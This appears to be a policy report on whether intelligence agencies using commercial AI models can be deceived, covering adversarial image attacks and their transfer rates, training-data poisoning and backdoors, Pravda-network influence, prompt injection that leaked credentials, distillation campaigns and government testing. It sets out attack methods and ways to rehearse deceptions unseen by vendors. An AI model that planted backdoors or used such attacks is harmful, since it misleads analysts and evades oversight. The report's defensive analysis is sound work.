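The results also suggest that a second model would often fail to catch the deception. The method failed on 22.8% of pictures with GPT-5.4 and 14.3% with Grok 4.3. If both models received the same 1,000 pictures, the method succeeded on both for at least 62.9% of them, even if no picture failed on both. If the versions of ChatGPT and Grok on Maven behaved like the public ones, an analyst who compared their answers would have found them agreeing on the false scene for most of the altered pictures.

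For such pictures, a close match between surrogate and target matters less than one might infer from the formula for P(D | S). The attack already works on about 80% of targets, so an extra test on a public copy of the deployed model can raise the success rate by at most about 20 percentage points. Knowing the right model would help far more against a translation engine with a transfer rate of 12%.

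Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found something similar with a different method. They covered parts of a picture, observed how a model's answers changed, and used this to decide where to concentrate their alterations. Their targets were GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method succeeded on up to 97% of pictures when they queried the target itself, and on up to 93% when they queried only an open-source model. Both figures are the best results reported, not averages, so they may overstate how often an attack would succeed. Still, an attacker who can't query the target seems to succeed almost as often as one who can when the input is a photograph.

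The alterations in that study were small. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the ratio is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared change. At 30 decibels the MSE is 0.001, which corresponds to a typical change of about 8 steps out of 255.

Researchers who propose an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones, but success rates have often fallen when others tested the attacks on newer models. *Chain of Attack* (2024) reports results that match or beat those of methods that query the target. Nie and colleagues tested a method abbreviated COA, apparently the same one, and its success rate averaged 0.6% on the ten commercial models. AnyAttack, another earlier method, succeeded 42% of the time on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test but only 2.3% on GPT-5.4 under the stricter rule. The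 methods' inventors reported the 77% and 93% success rates, and other researchers may get lower ones.

Smaller changes also work less well. Across six commercial models, Nie and colleagues' average success rate fell from 81.4% at ε = 16/255 to 47.7% at 8/255. Seed 2.0 was much more resistant than the other models. The new method misled it 49.2% of the time, and none of the six older methods did so more than 23.4% of the time. The way its developers built or trained it may make it a better second reader than another model that resembles ChatGPT, but Nie and colleagues did not identify the cause of its resistance.

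An attack can count as a success even if the model's description lacks the details the attacker needs. Li and colleagues gave each target picture several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many matched the model's description of the altered picture. GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least one keyword for 82% of the pictures, more than half the keywords for 54%, and every keyword for 13%. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 31%, 18% and 3%. An attacker therefore has a much better chance of getting a model to mention vehicles than of getting it to report eight launchers of a particular type.

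The evidence that attacks transfer poorly between models is clearer for satellite images. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) studies models that compare pictures of the same place from different dates and label what has changed, which is close to the work NGA has ordered from Vantor. Attacks made on a model of one design were substantially weaker against a model of another design than attacks made with full access to that second model. The researchers concluded that many of the alterations exploited weaknesses specific to one model. They warned that this does not prove the models are secure, because they had not tried better surrogates, methods designed to improve transfer, or queries to the target.

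This result suggests that the high rates on commercial chatbots may not carry over to specialised imagery tools. Chatbots and the CLIP encoders both learned to connect pictures with language, and the attacks in the photograph tests exploit that shared training. A change detector that learned mainly from labelled satellite images may have much less in common with any public surrogate. But if vendors replace such detectors with models that accept typed descriptions, they may also introduce the same weakness.

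### What changes in a working pipeline

Software may resize an image, correct it for angle and light, and pass it through several models before an analyst sees it. Resizing alone is an unreliable defence because attackers can vary the image's size while they prepare the alteration. Hu and colleagues found that doing so made their attacks much more effective. Attacks on commercial models also had to survive the processing each company applies to uploaded files. Correcting a satellite image for angle and atmosphere might disrupt a fine pattern more than resizing does, because it changes the image in other ways.

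An agency may also use a model only as a filter, asking it a yes-or-no question such as whether an image contains a launcher. Nie and colleagues tested a comparable civilian task, in which models flagged images showing violence, illegal activity, or sexual or shocking content. The alterations reduced the average detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models sometimes justified the wrong answer with a harmless description, such as a decorated kitchen for a violent scene.

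Other parts of a pipeline might expose the deception, for example by supplying a retrieved report or a radar image that contradicts the altered photograph. The models in the photograph tests received only an image and a question.

No published test uses a classified deployment. The commercial targets were public services running public versions of the models, and the specialised models came from civilian research. A classified copy with the same weights as GPT-5.4 would probably misread many of the same altered photographs, since the attack does not depend on a particular question or on access to the model. We have much less evidence for predicting how often a tuned military model would misread an altered email, because the best transfer figures for text come from translation services as they were in 2020.

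## Studies of poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an adversary tries to create a new weakness in a model, whereas transfer attacks exploit weaknesses the model already has. If the poisoning works, every copy of the model's weights contains the new weakness, including copies behind an air gap. The adversary could use the public version of the model to check for it.

Many experiments concern backdoors. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input, and then does what the attacker chose. A backdoored translation model might handle thousands of emails correctly but drop the word "not" whenever an email mentions a certain depot. The largest experiments have tested simpler effects.

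### Expired domains and Wikipedia archives

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could get material into the huge datasets that developers use. Publishers of image datasets often released only captions and web addresses, and each user downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the domains had since expired, so anyone who bought them could put different pictures at those addresses. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the pictures in either of two popular datasets.

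Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of a 400-million-picture dataset and trained a CLIP model on it. The model put a chosen picture in the wrong category, as intended, 60% of the time. They tried only ten categories, so the figure is rough. A flaw planted in a popular encoder like CLIP could affect several vendors' detectors.

Carlini and colleagues also found that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia would copy each article into its public archive. A false edit made just before the copy would stay in the archive even if volunteers corrected the article within minutes. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way.

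The researchers looked for signs that somebody had bought expired domains to poison two of the image datasets, and found none. Six of the ten datasets they studied have since gained checks that reveal whether a picture has changed. However, three datasets were released without such checks after the first version of the paper.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be impractical for a large model. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training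 set.

The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a text has n tokens and pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/50, its perplexity on that text is 50. An attack counted as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough for a successful attack at any size.

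For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. If an attack had required 0.1% of the tokens, as previously assumed, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length. Almost any intelligence service could carry out an attack with 250 documents, provided they got into the training set.

The experiment has serious limits as evidence about deployed models. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and an analyst would notice gibberish output at once. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poisoning depends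 on both its size and how far its training has progressed, so the figure of 250 may not hold for all models.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made little difference to the attack's success. This could matter to an agency that fine-tunes a model on material it has collected, such as intercepted emails, because an adversary may have written some of it. But each poisoned example in the experiment was a request paired with an answer, which gives an attacker much more control than an email does.

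### What survives filtering and later training

Developers discard most of the web pages they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text planted in public comment sections would survive this filtering. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

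Multiplying the rates that Graf and colleagues measured (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives a success rate of about 0.13% per page tried. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is a large campaign but a feasible one for a state. The true number of pages could be higher, because the researchers simulated the comments on stored pages, where no website could block them as spam, and used the filters of only one open dataset.

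The researchers also tested whether slanted text changes a model's preferences. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on passages that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these passages made up 0.1% of the training tokens, the largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on ordinary sample conversations, the difference shrank from 19 percentage points to less than 3. Larger models lost more of the slant than smaller ones.

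*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend for a backdoor. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the training data of three small models, then trained each model on clean data as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. When the trigger appeared, a successful attack made the agent issue a command to download and run the attacker's program. The table shows how often this happened after all the clean training.

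| Model size (parameters) | Trigger was an ordinary file path | Trigger was a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. A prompt with only a 2% chance of success on each attempt would still count about 48% of the time, because 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48. An agency that processes a planted email once therefore faces a lower risk than the figures in the table. Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string at a dose of only 2,500 documents, and the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run.

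The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the command without the trigger. An agency could therefore test a model's general ability before accepting it and miss the backdoor. On a closed network, the command's download would fail. But a trigger as ordinary as a file path could appear there without anyone planting it, and a backdoor that altered a translation would work without an outside connection.

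It is unclear which of the two results applies better to a deception against an intelligence agency. Planting the false claim that a rocket fuel factory makes fertiliser resembles the slanted text, which later training mostly neutralised. A phrase that makes a model leave out the rest of a message resembles the backdoor, which survived later training. Hu and colleagues tested only a fixed command, and they don't know whether more flexible behaviour would last as well. Neither team tested translation or summarising.

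### Pages that several vendors may share

A planted flaw could also reach models from different companies. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in one large open training set and all of the documents in two others. If commercial developers draw on the same pages, buying from a second vendor may not avoid the flaw. However, each company filters its data and trains its models differently, so the same pages could create a backdoor in one model and have no effect on another. An agency can't easily check which models are affected because, as Khlaaf and colleagues complained, it can't trace a commercial model's training data.

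Governments already supply some of this shared text through their news outlets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million state media articles in two open training sets. These made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 93% of those pages, up from 39% in 2013. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages.

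The proportions are much higher in some languages with little text online. State media supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with 1.0% of the Russian and 0.2% of the Chinese. The figures include independent public broadcasters, and the "controlled" category includes the US government's Radio Free Asia, so not all of this material is hostile. Still, an agency that relies on a model for one of these languages may depend on text from very few sources, and models from several vendors may have learned from the same sources.

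This text may influence models even if nobody published it for that purpose. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Waight and colleagues, in which further training on Chinese state-coordinated media made models more favourable to China's government. A favourable tone is very different from a mistranslated email, but it might affect how a model summarises an ambiguous one.

### The Pravda network

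The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through the web involves Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) puts the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez, who work for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, they debunked the claims in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in the rest.

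Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the Pravda network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests web search. Others took the finding to be about training, as in the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). But NewsGuard's 33% does not measure how much any model learned from Pravda in training. The network may well have reached training data too, since DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found its sites among Wikipedia's sources. At least one developer has filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes.

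Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed that the Pravda network had manipulated the models. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question in several sessions in Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. Nearly all these citations came in answers about obscure claims that reliable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had encountered "data voids", topics on which a search finds few good sources.

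They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting some claims even though the chatbots had flagged them as false. These differences could explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%, and timing may explain some of it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that chatbots begin to cite corrections as they appear, so a later test may find fewer errors. The academic study is also small, since all 416 answers came from the same 13 questions.

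The two explanations are compatible, because someone could deliberately exploit a data void by publishing false pages on a subject that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues could not rule this out but thought it unlikely, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

The test by Alyukov and colleagues also can't show whether Pravda had poisoned any model's training data. They reasoned that successful manipulation would lead chatbots to cite Pravda sites in answers to many kinds of question. But a citation usually means the chatbot found the page by searching, and a model can repeat something it learned in training without citing anything. All the chatbots had web search and determined automatically when to use it, according to the study's methodological appendix. To separate the effects of search and training,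 researchers would have to ask the same questions with search turned off.

### Live search and closed networks

An air-gapped copy of a chatbot keeps what it learned in training but can't search the live web, so NewsGuard's 33% can't be used as an estimate for ChatGPT on a classified network. The better results in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) can't be used either. In that test, six chatbots with web access debunked Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. The falsehoods first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the test took place in mid-July. The newest ones could hardly have been in any model's training data, so the chatbots must have relied largely on what they found online.

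Cutting off live search keeps out both false pages and corrections. But an agency can still bring in false pages by importing web content, which open-source intelligence analysts do as part of their job. Li and colleagues gave models state media articles to consult before answering questions about territorial disputes. The models' answers shifted towards the claims of the country that published the articles, most strongly when the articles were in English. If several agencies loaded the same collection of foreign news into different models, the models' answers could all shift in the same direction, even if the models had no training data in common.

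Data voids are a particular problem for intelligence work. Fact-checkers had already debunked the falsehoods in NPR's test, but none will have checked a private email about a rocket-fuel depot. A model processing the email can compare it only with the agency's own files and what it learned in training. However, the chatbot audits tested whether models could recognise false claims about public events, and an agency often only wants an email translated or summarised. A model can summarise a forged email accurately and still pass on its false claims, so a chatbot's score in these audits is a poor guide to how often it would misread such an email.

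## Reports of adversaries using public models, and government testing

OpenAI and Anthropic can see how customers use their models, and both publish reports on state-linked groups they have banned. These reports are the best public evidence of what foreign services do with American models, and most of the uses they describe are hacking, propaganda and office work. American companies and agencies also accuse Chinese AI developers of copying American models on a very large scale. A foreign service could practise on such a copy without the original developer seeing it.

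### Espionage and forgery

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic linked one of them to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including defence and intelligence bodies. They used AI to choose targets, send phishing emails, carry out parts of the break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

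The hackers also had AI agents test their malware against security products. The agents rebuilt the malware whenever a product detected it, and repeated this until none did, before the hackers prepared it for use against real targets. A forger could use the same loop with a translation model in place of the security products, rewriting a letter until the translation dropped the "not". Anthropic did not report that the group had done this, but the hackers had already automated the trial and error it would take.

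The group also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. The group may have wanted to copy the design or to learn what the drone would fail to recognise. A theft like this could give a foreign service a specialised military model that no company would rent to it.

Another espionage operation used Claude. Its Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, were probably based in Changsha. They tested exploits on laboratory copies of security products and used thirteen AI agents to collect open material such as US military doctrine and contract notices. Another program summarised and scored the material in the style of intelligence reports. Anthropic did not name an agency behind the operators, but it judged that the collection matched China's intelligence priorities. If Claude wrote the summaries, the operators and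 the Pentagon were relying on the same family of models at about the same time, and an American agency could have tested a false contract notice on Claude before posting it for the operators to find.

Some of the influence operations involved forgery. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user had Claude write pro-Russian material for a local radio station without the usual signs of automated text. The user also forged government documents, including defence ministry communications, from original design files. Anthropic linked the user to a branch of the Wagner group that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to control. Anthropic did not report whom the forgeries were meant to fool.

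OpenAI has published similar cases. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese-linked users who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas, asked for code to automate their social media accounts, and had ChatGPT polish their work reports. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a person associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that accounts it banned had promoted an institute in Israel that called itself an "expert community". An open-source analyst could easily mistake such an institute's papers for independent expertise, and a model could easily summarise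 them as if they were.

Criminals provided the clearest case of planted text misleading a working AI system. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking group inserted instructions into an AI vendor's automated testing environment, causing it to disclose the credentials it held. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, using one method with small changes for each. Anthropic did not say how many attacks succeeded, but the group's behaviour fits the old argument that software monoculture lets one attack work against many targets.

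### The distillation campaigns

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is common and legitimate when a developer does it with its own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought it from resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

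Anthropic has since reported much larger numbers. The table gives its counts, which cover periods of different lengths, some of them overlapping.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Campaign disclosed February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Anthropic |
| Moonshot AI | Campaign disclosed February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Anthropic |
| MiniMax | Campaign disclosed February 2026 | Over 13 million | Anthropic |
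| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | EconoTimes |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | EconoTimes |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | EconoTimes |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | EconoTimes |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | EconoTimes |

The later figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). By these counts, DeepSeek exchanged about 80 times as many messages with Claude in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign Anthropic disclosed in February. Better detection may explain part of the increase.

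Lawfare notes that in February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of harvesting their models. OpenAI described networks of unauthorised resellers in a letter to Congress that month, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

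The government has backed the companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported a White House memo on the subject in April. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). They judged that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the campaigns.

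Nearly all of this evidence comes from the accusers. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, which would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it. But nobody has independently published the server logs or account records behind the most recent allegations, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, and Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". A former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime argued in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) that Anthropic wanted to hold back China's AI industry. The accusing companies have a commercial motive to complain, but several rivals and three agencies describe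 the same methods, so large campaigns probably took place, even if the exact counts are wrong.

### What a copy is worth to a deceiver

The owner of a distilled model, like the owner of a downloaded one, can test it as often as they like without the original vendor watching, and can work directly from the weights. Wallace and colleagues' translation experiments suggest that attacks developed on a copy also transfer to the original better than attacks developed on a separately trained model.

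The Chinese developers, however, were trying to build competitive products. According to Anthropic, the campaigns it disclosed in February mainly targeted coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. A model that has learned to write software like Claude may not make the same mistakes when reading a Russian email. Moonshot also targeted computer vision, which would be more useful to someone testing altered photographs.

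The copies are also trained on more than one model. The September advisory accused DeepSeek of running campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, The Next Web reported. Mixing their answers would blur the peculiarities of each, so the resulting model would probably be a worse stand-in for Claude than one trained on Claude alone. But a mistake that all four models make could easily survive the mixing. A foreign service would find those shared mistakes especially useful against the Pentagon, which now uses several vendors and doesn't announce which model processes which material.

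A foreign service could benefit without running a campaign of its own, because anything that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's open-weight models have absorbed from Claude or GPT can be downloaded for free. Just Security raises the concern that China's military and intelligence services will gain capabilities this way. They may also gain some of the American models' weaknesses.

Copying can also be fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Training and testing a copy takes time, but under the Pentagon's 30-day rule, a developer that starts on the day of a model's release might have a copy at about the time the classified networks receive the original.

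EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's new safeguards cut the data distillers obtained by 90% to 99%, by the company's own early estimate. International Business Times UK relayed anonymous claims that the Chinese developers then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Distillers can also buy other people's saved conversations with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this much harder to stop than direct attacks.

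The September advisory also suggested that vendors subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that innocent customers would get worse answers and have no way to know. The measure could also mislead a forger who tests a letter on the public model before planting it for an agency to find. If the vendor made the public model mistranslate the letter, the forger would plant it expecting the same error, but the agency's copy would translate it correctly. This would work only if the vendor already suspected the forger.

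### Why a rehearsed deception would rarely come to light

In the operations described above, the companies reported no case of someone testing false material on a commercial model and then planting it for an intelligence service to collect. The lack of reports is not very reassuring, because there are good reasons to think the companies would miss such a case.

A rehearsal needs little traffic. If a model misreads 5% of a forger's drafts, the forger would have to test about 100 to find five that work. Testing each draft under ten system prompts would take about 1,000 queries. The accounts in the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges each, so the forger would need only as much traffic as one or two of those accounts. Anthropic detected the campaigns through the high volume and repetitiveness of requests across all the accounts.

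A forger's requests would also look ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, and a forger would make requests of this kind. A logistics email about rocket fuel contains nothing a vendor would want to block. Safeguards that hide a model's reasoning would not help much, because the forger needs only the translation or summary.

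Monitoring is harder still if the forger uses somebody else's account, because the activity appears to come from the account's owner. Anthropic found a growing trade in stolen API keys, the passwords that let software use a model. Buying access from criminals is risky, though. One group that sold cheap access to Claude secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, so a forger who bought from it would have been practising on the wrong surrogate.

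These controls apply only to closed models. No company can ban someone from a model they have already downloaded, and the photograph experiments needed only free encoders. Bans have limits even on closed models. OpenAI described a Chinese network that kept posting on X after losing its ChatGPT accounts. A ban would also come too late to stop a forger whose letter had already passed its test.

The vendor also cannot track material after it leaves the platform. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see what an influence operation does after it goes live, and that it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to find out. A planted letter may leave no public evidence. Only the deceived agency could connect the letter to a mistaken report, and if the deception worked, the agency may never learn of it. An agency that did find out would have reason to keep quiet, because disclosure would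 reveal what it intercepts and which model it uses.

Some invented numbers show how little the silence proves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a forger uses a closed model, a 20% chance that the vendor then notices, and a 50% chance that it publishes the case. If somebody has rehearsed a deception, the chance of a public report is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05

Someone who began by thinking it 50% likely that a rehearsal had taken place, and then saw no report, should lower the estimate only to

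(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49

The lack of public reports doesn't support the opposite conclusion either. A foreign service may have found that older methods of deception work well enough, or that it can't predict which model will process its letter.

### Tests of what models can do

The NSA now calls its AI Security Center the SI Security Center on its website. The centre's stated work includes finding and countering vulnerabilities in AI and promoting good security practice. It is an obvious place to test whether models can be deceived, but the public record of the NSA's testing is mostly about how well models can hack.

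That focus comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directs the NSA, CISA and the Treasury to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, developers can voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify. The order forbids mandatory licensing.

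A test of hacking ability measures the harm a model could do in the wrong hands, but not whether the same model would drop a "not" from a Russian email. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws might be easily misled by an altered photograph, and so might a model that is poor at finding them.

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he did not name the companies involved or confirm that any had provided an unreleased model. However, the White House told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, which are the ones an adversary can most easily practise on. The exclusion makes sense for a programme based on access before release, but it means that the programme won't compare the government's models with the surrogates that anyone can download.

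Defense One also relayed a New York Times report that the NSA was already using a version of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally. Officials told the newspaper the agency was using it to test the defences of US military networks and look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. This is a rare public link between an intelligence agency and a particular model, though the work again involves computer networks.

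Outsiders may now learn less about the results of government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, also tests models. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI examine their models before release. In June, a US senator wrote about reports that CAISI had received orders to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If the reports are right, the public might not hear about a shared weakness that the government finds in several vendors' models.

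### What NSPM-11 requires

The assurance clause of NSPM-11, the June memorandum, requires the AI that agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". Those circumstances could include an attack such as a planted letter, as well as bad weather or a dialect that the model has rarely seen. The memorandum mentions adversarial attacks in its definition of incident response, which covers what agencies do when a system fails.

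The clause also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade a system they depend on. A contract can stop a vendor from switching off its model, but not a foreign officer from writing an email that the model misreads. If agencies took the wording literally, they would have to show that no adversary could degrade a model through the material it processes, which nobody knows how to do for a language model.

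Several provisions of the memorandum could lead to useful tests. The NSA's director, acting for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. These methods may stay secret, since the memorandum allows publication only "where appropriate". A separate plan for more computing power was to include a test range for national security uses of AI, if money was available. The memorandum also requires the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced models, including from distillation. The partnerships may include joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

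Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, supports the approach. In Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he argues that the government must build its own means of testing because it depends on technology that it did not design and can't replicate. He warns that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts whether people will trust the administration to carry out what it has written.

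Nguyen treats the use of several vendors as protection against any one of them becoming a choke point. This benefit does not depend on the vendors' models making different errors. Even if three vendors' models all misread the same letter, the Pentagon would still have bargaining power, and a replacement if one company withdrew.

### Whether anyone tests for shared failures

Research agencies have worked more directly on deception. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to develop defences against attacks such as altered inputs. IARPA's TrojAI programme sought ways to detect backdoors in trained models. DARPA's later SABER programme aims to build a red team for AI systems used on the battlefield. SABER is the closest to the problem intelligence agencies face, because a red team can attack a complete system, including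 the camera, the software that prepares the image and the person who reads the result.

The stated aims of all three programmes concern weaknesses in individual models or systems. Detecting shared failures requires a different kind of test, because two models that each misread 50 of 1,000 altered documents get the same score whether they misread the same documents or different ones.

NSPM-11 does not explicitly require anyone to make this comparison. The agencies would already have most of what they need, since the memorandum orders them to buy from several vendors and develop common test methods. They would mainly have to give every model the same deceptive material and keep the results for each item. The NSA may already do this in secret. A company testing its own model can't easily make the comparison for the government, because it has no access to its competitors' classified copies.
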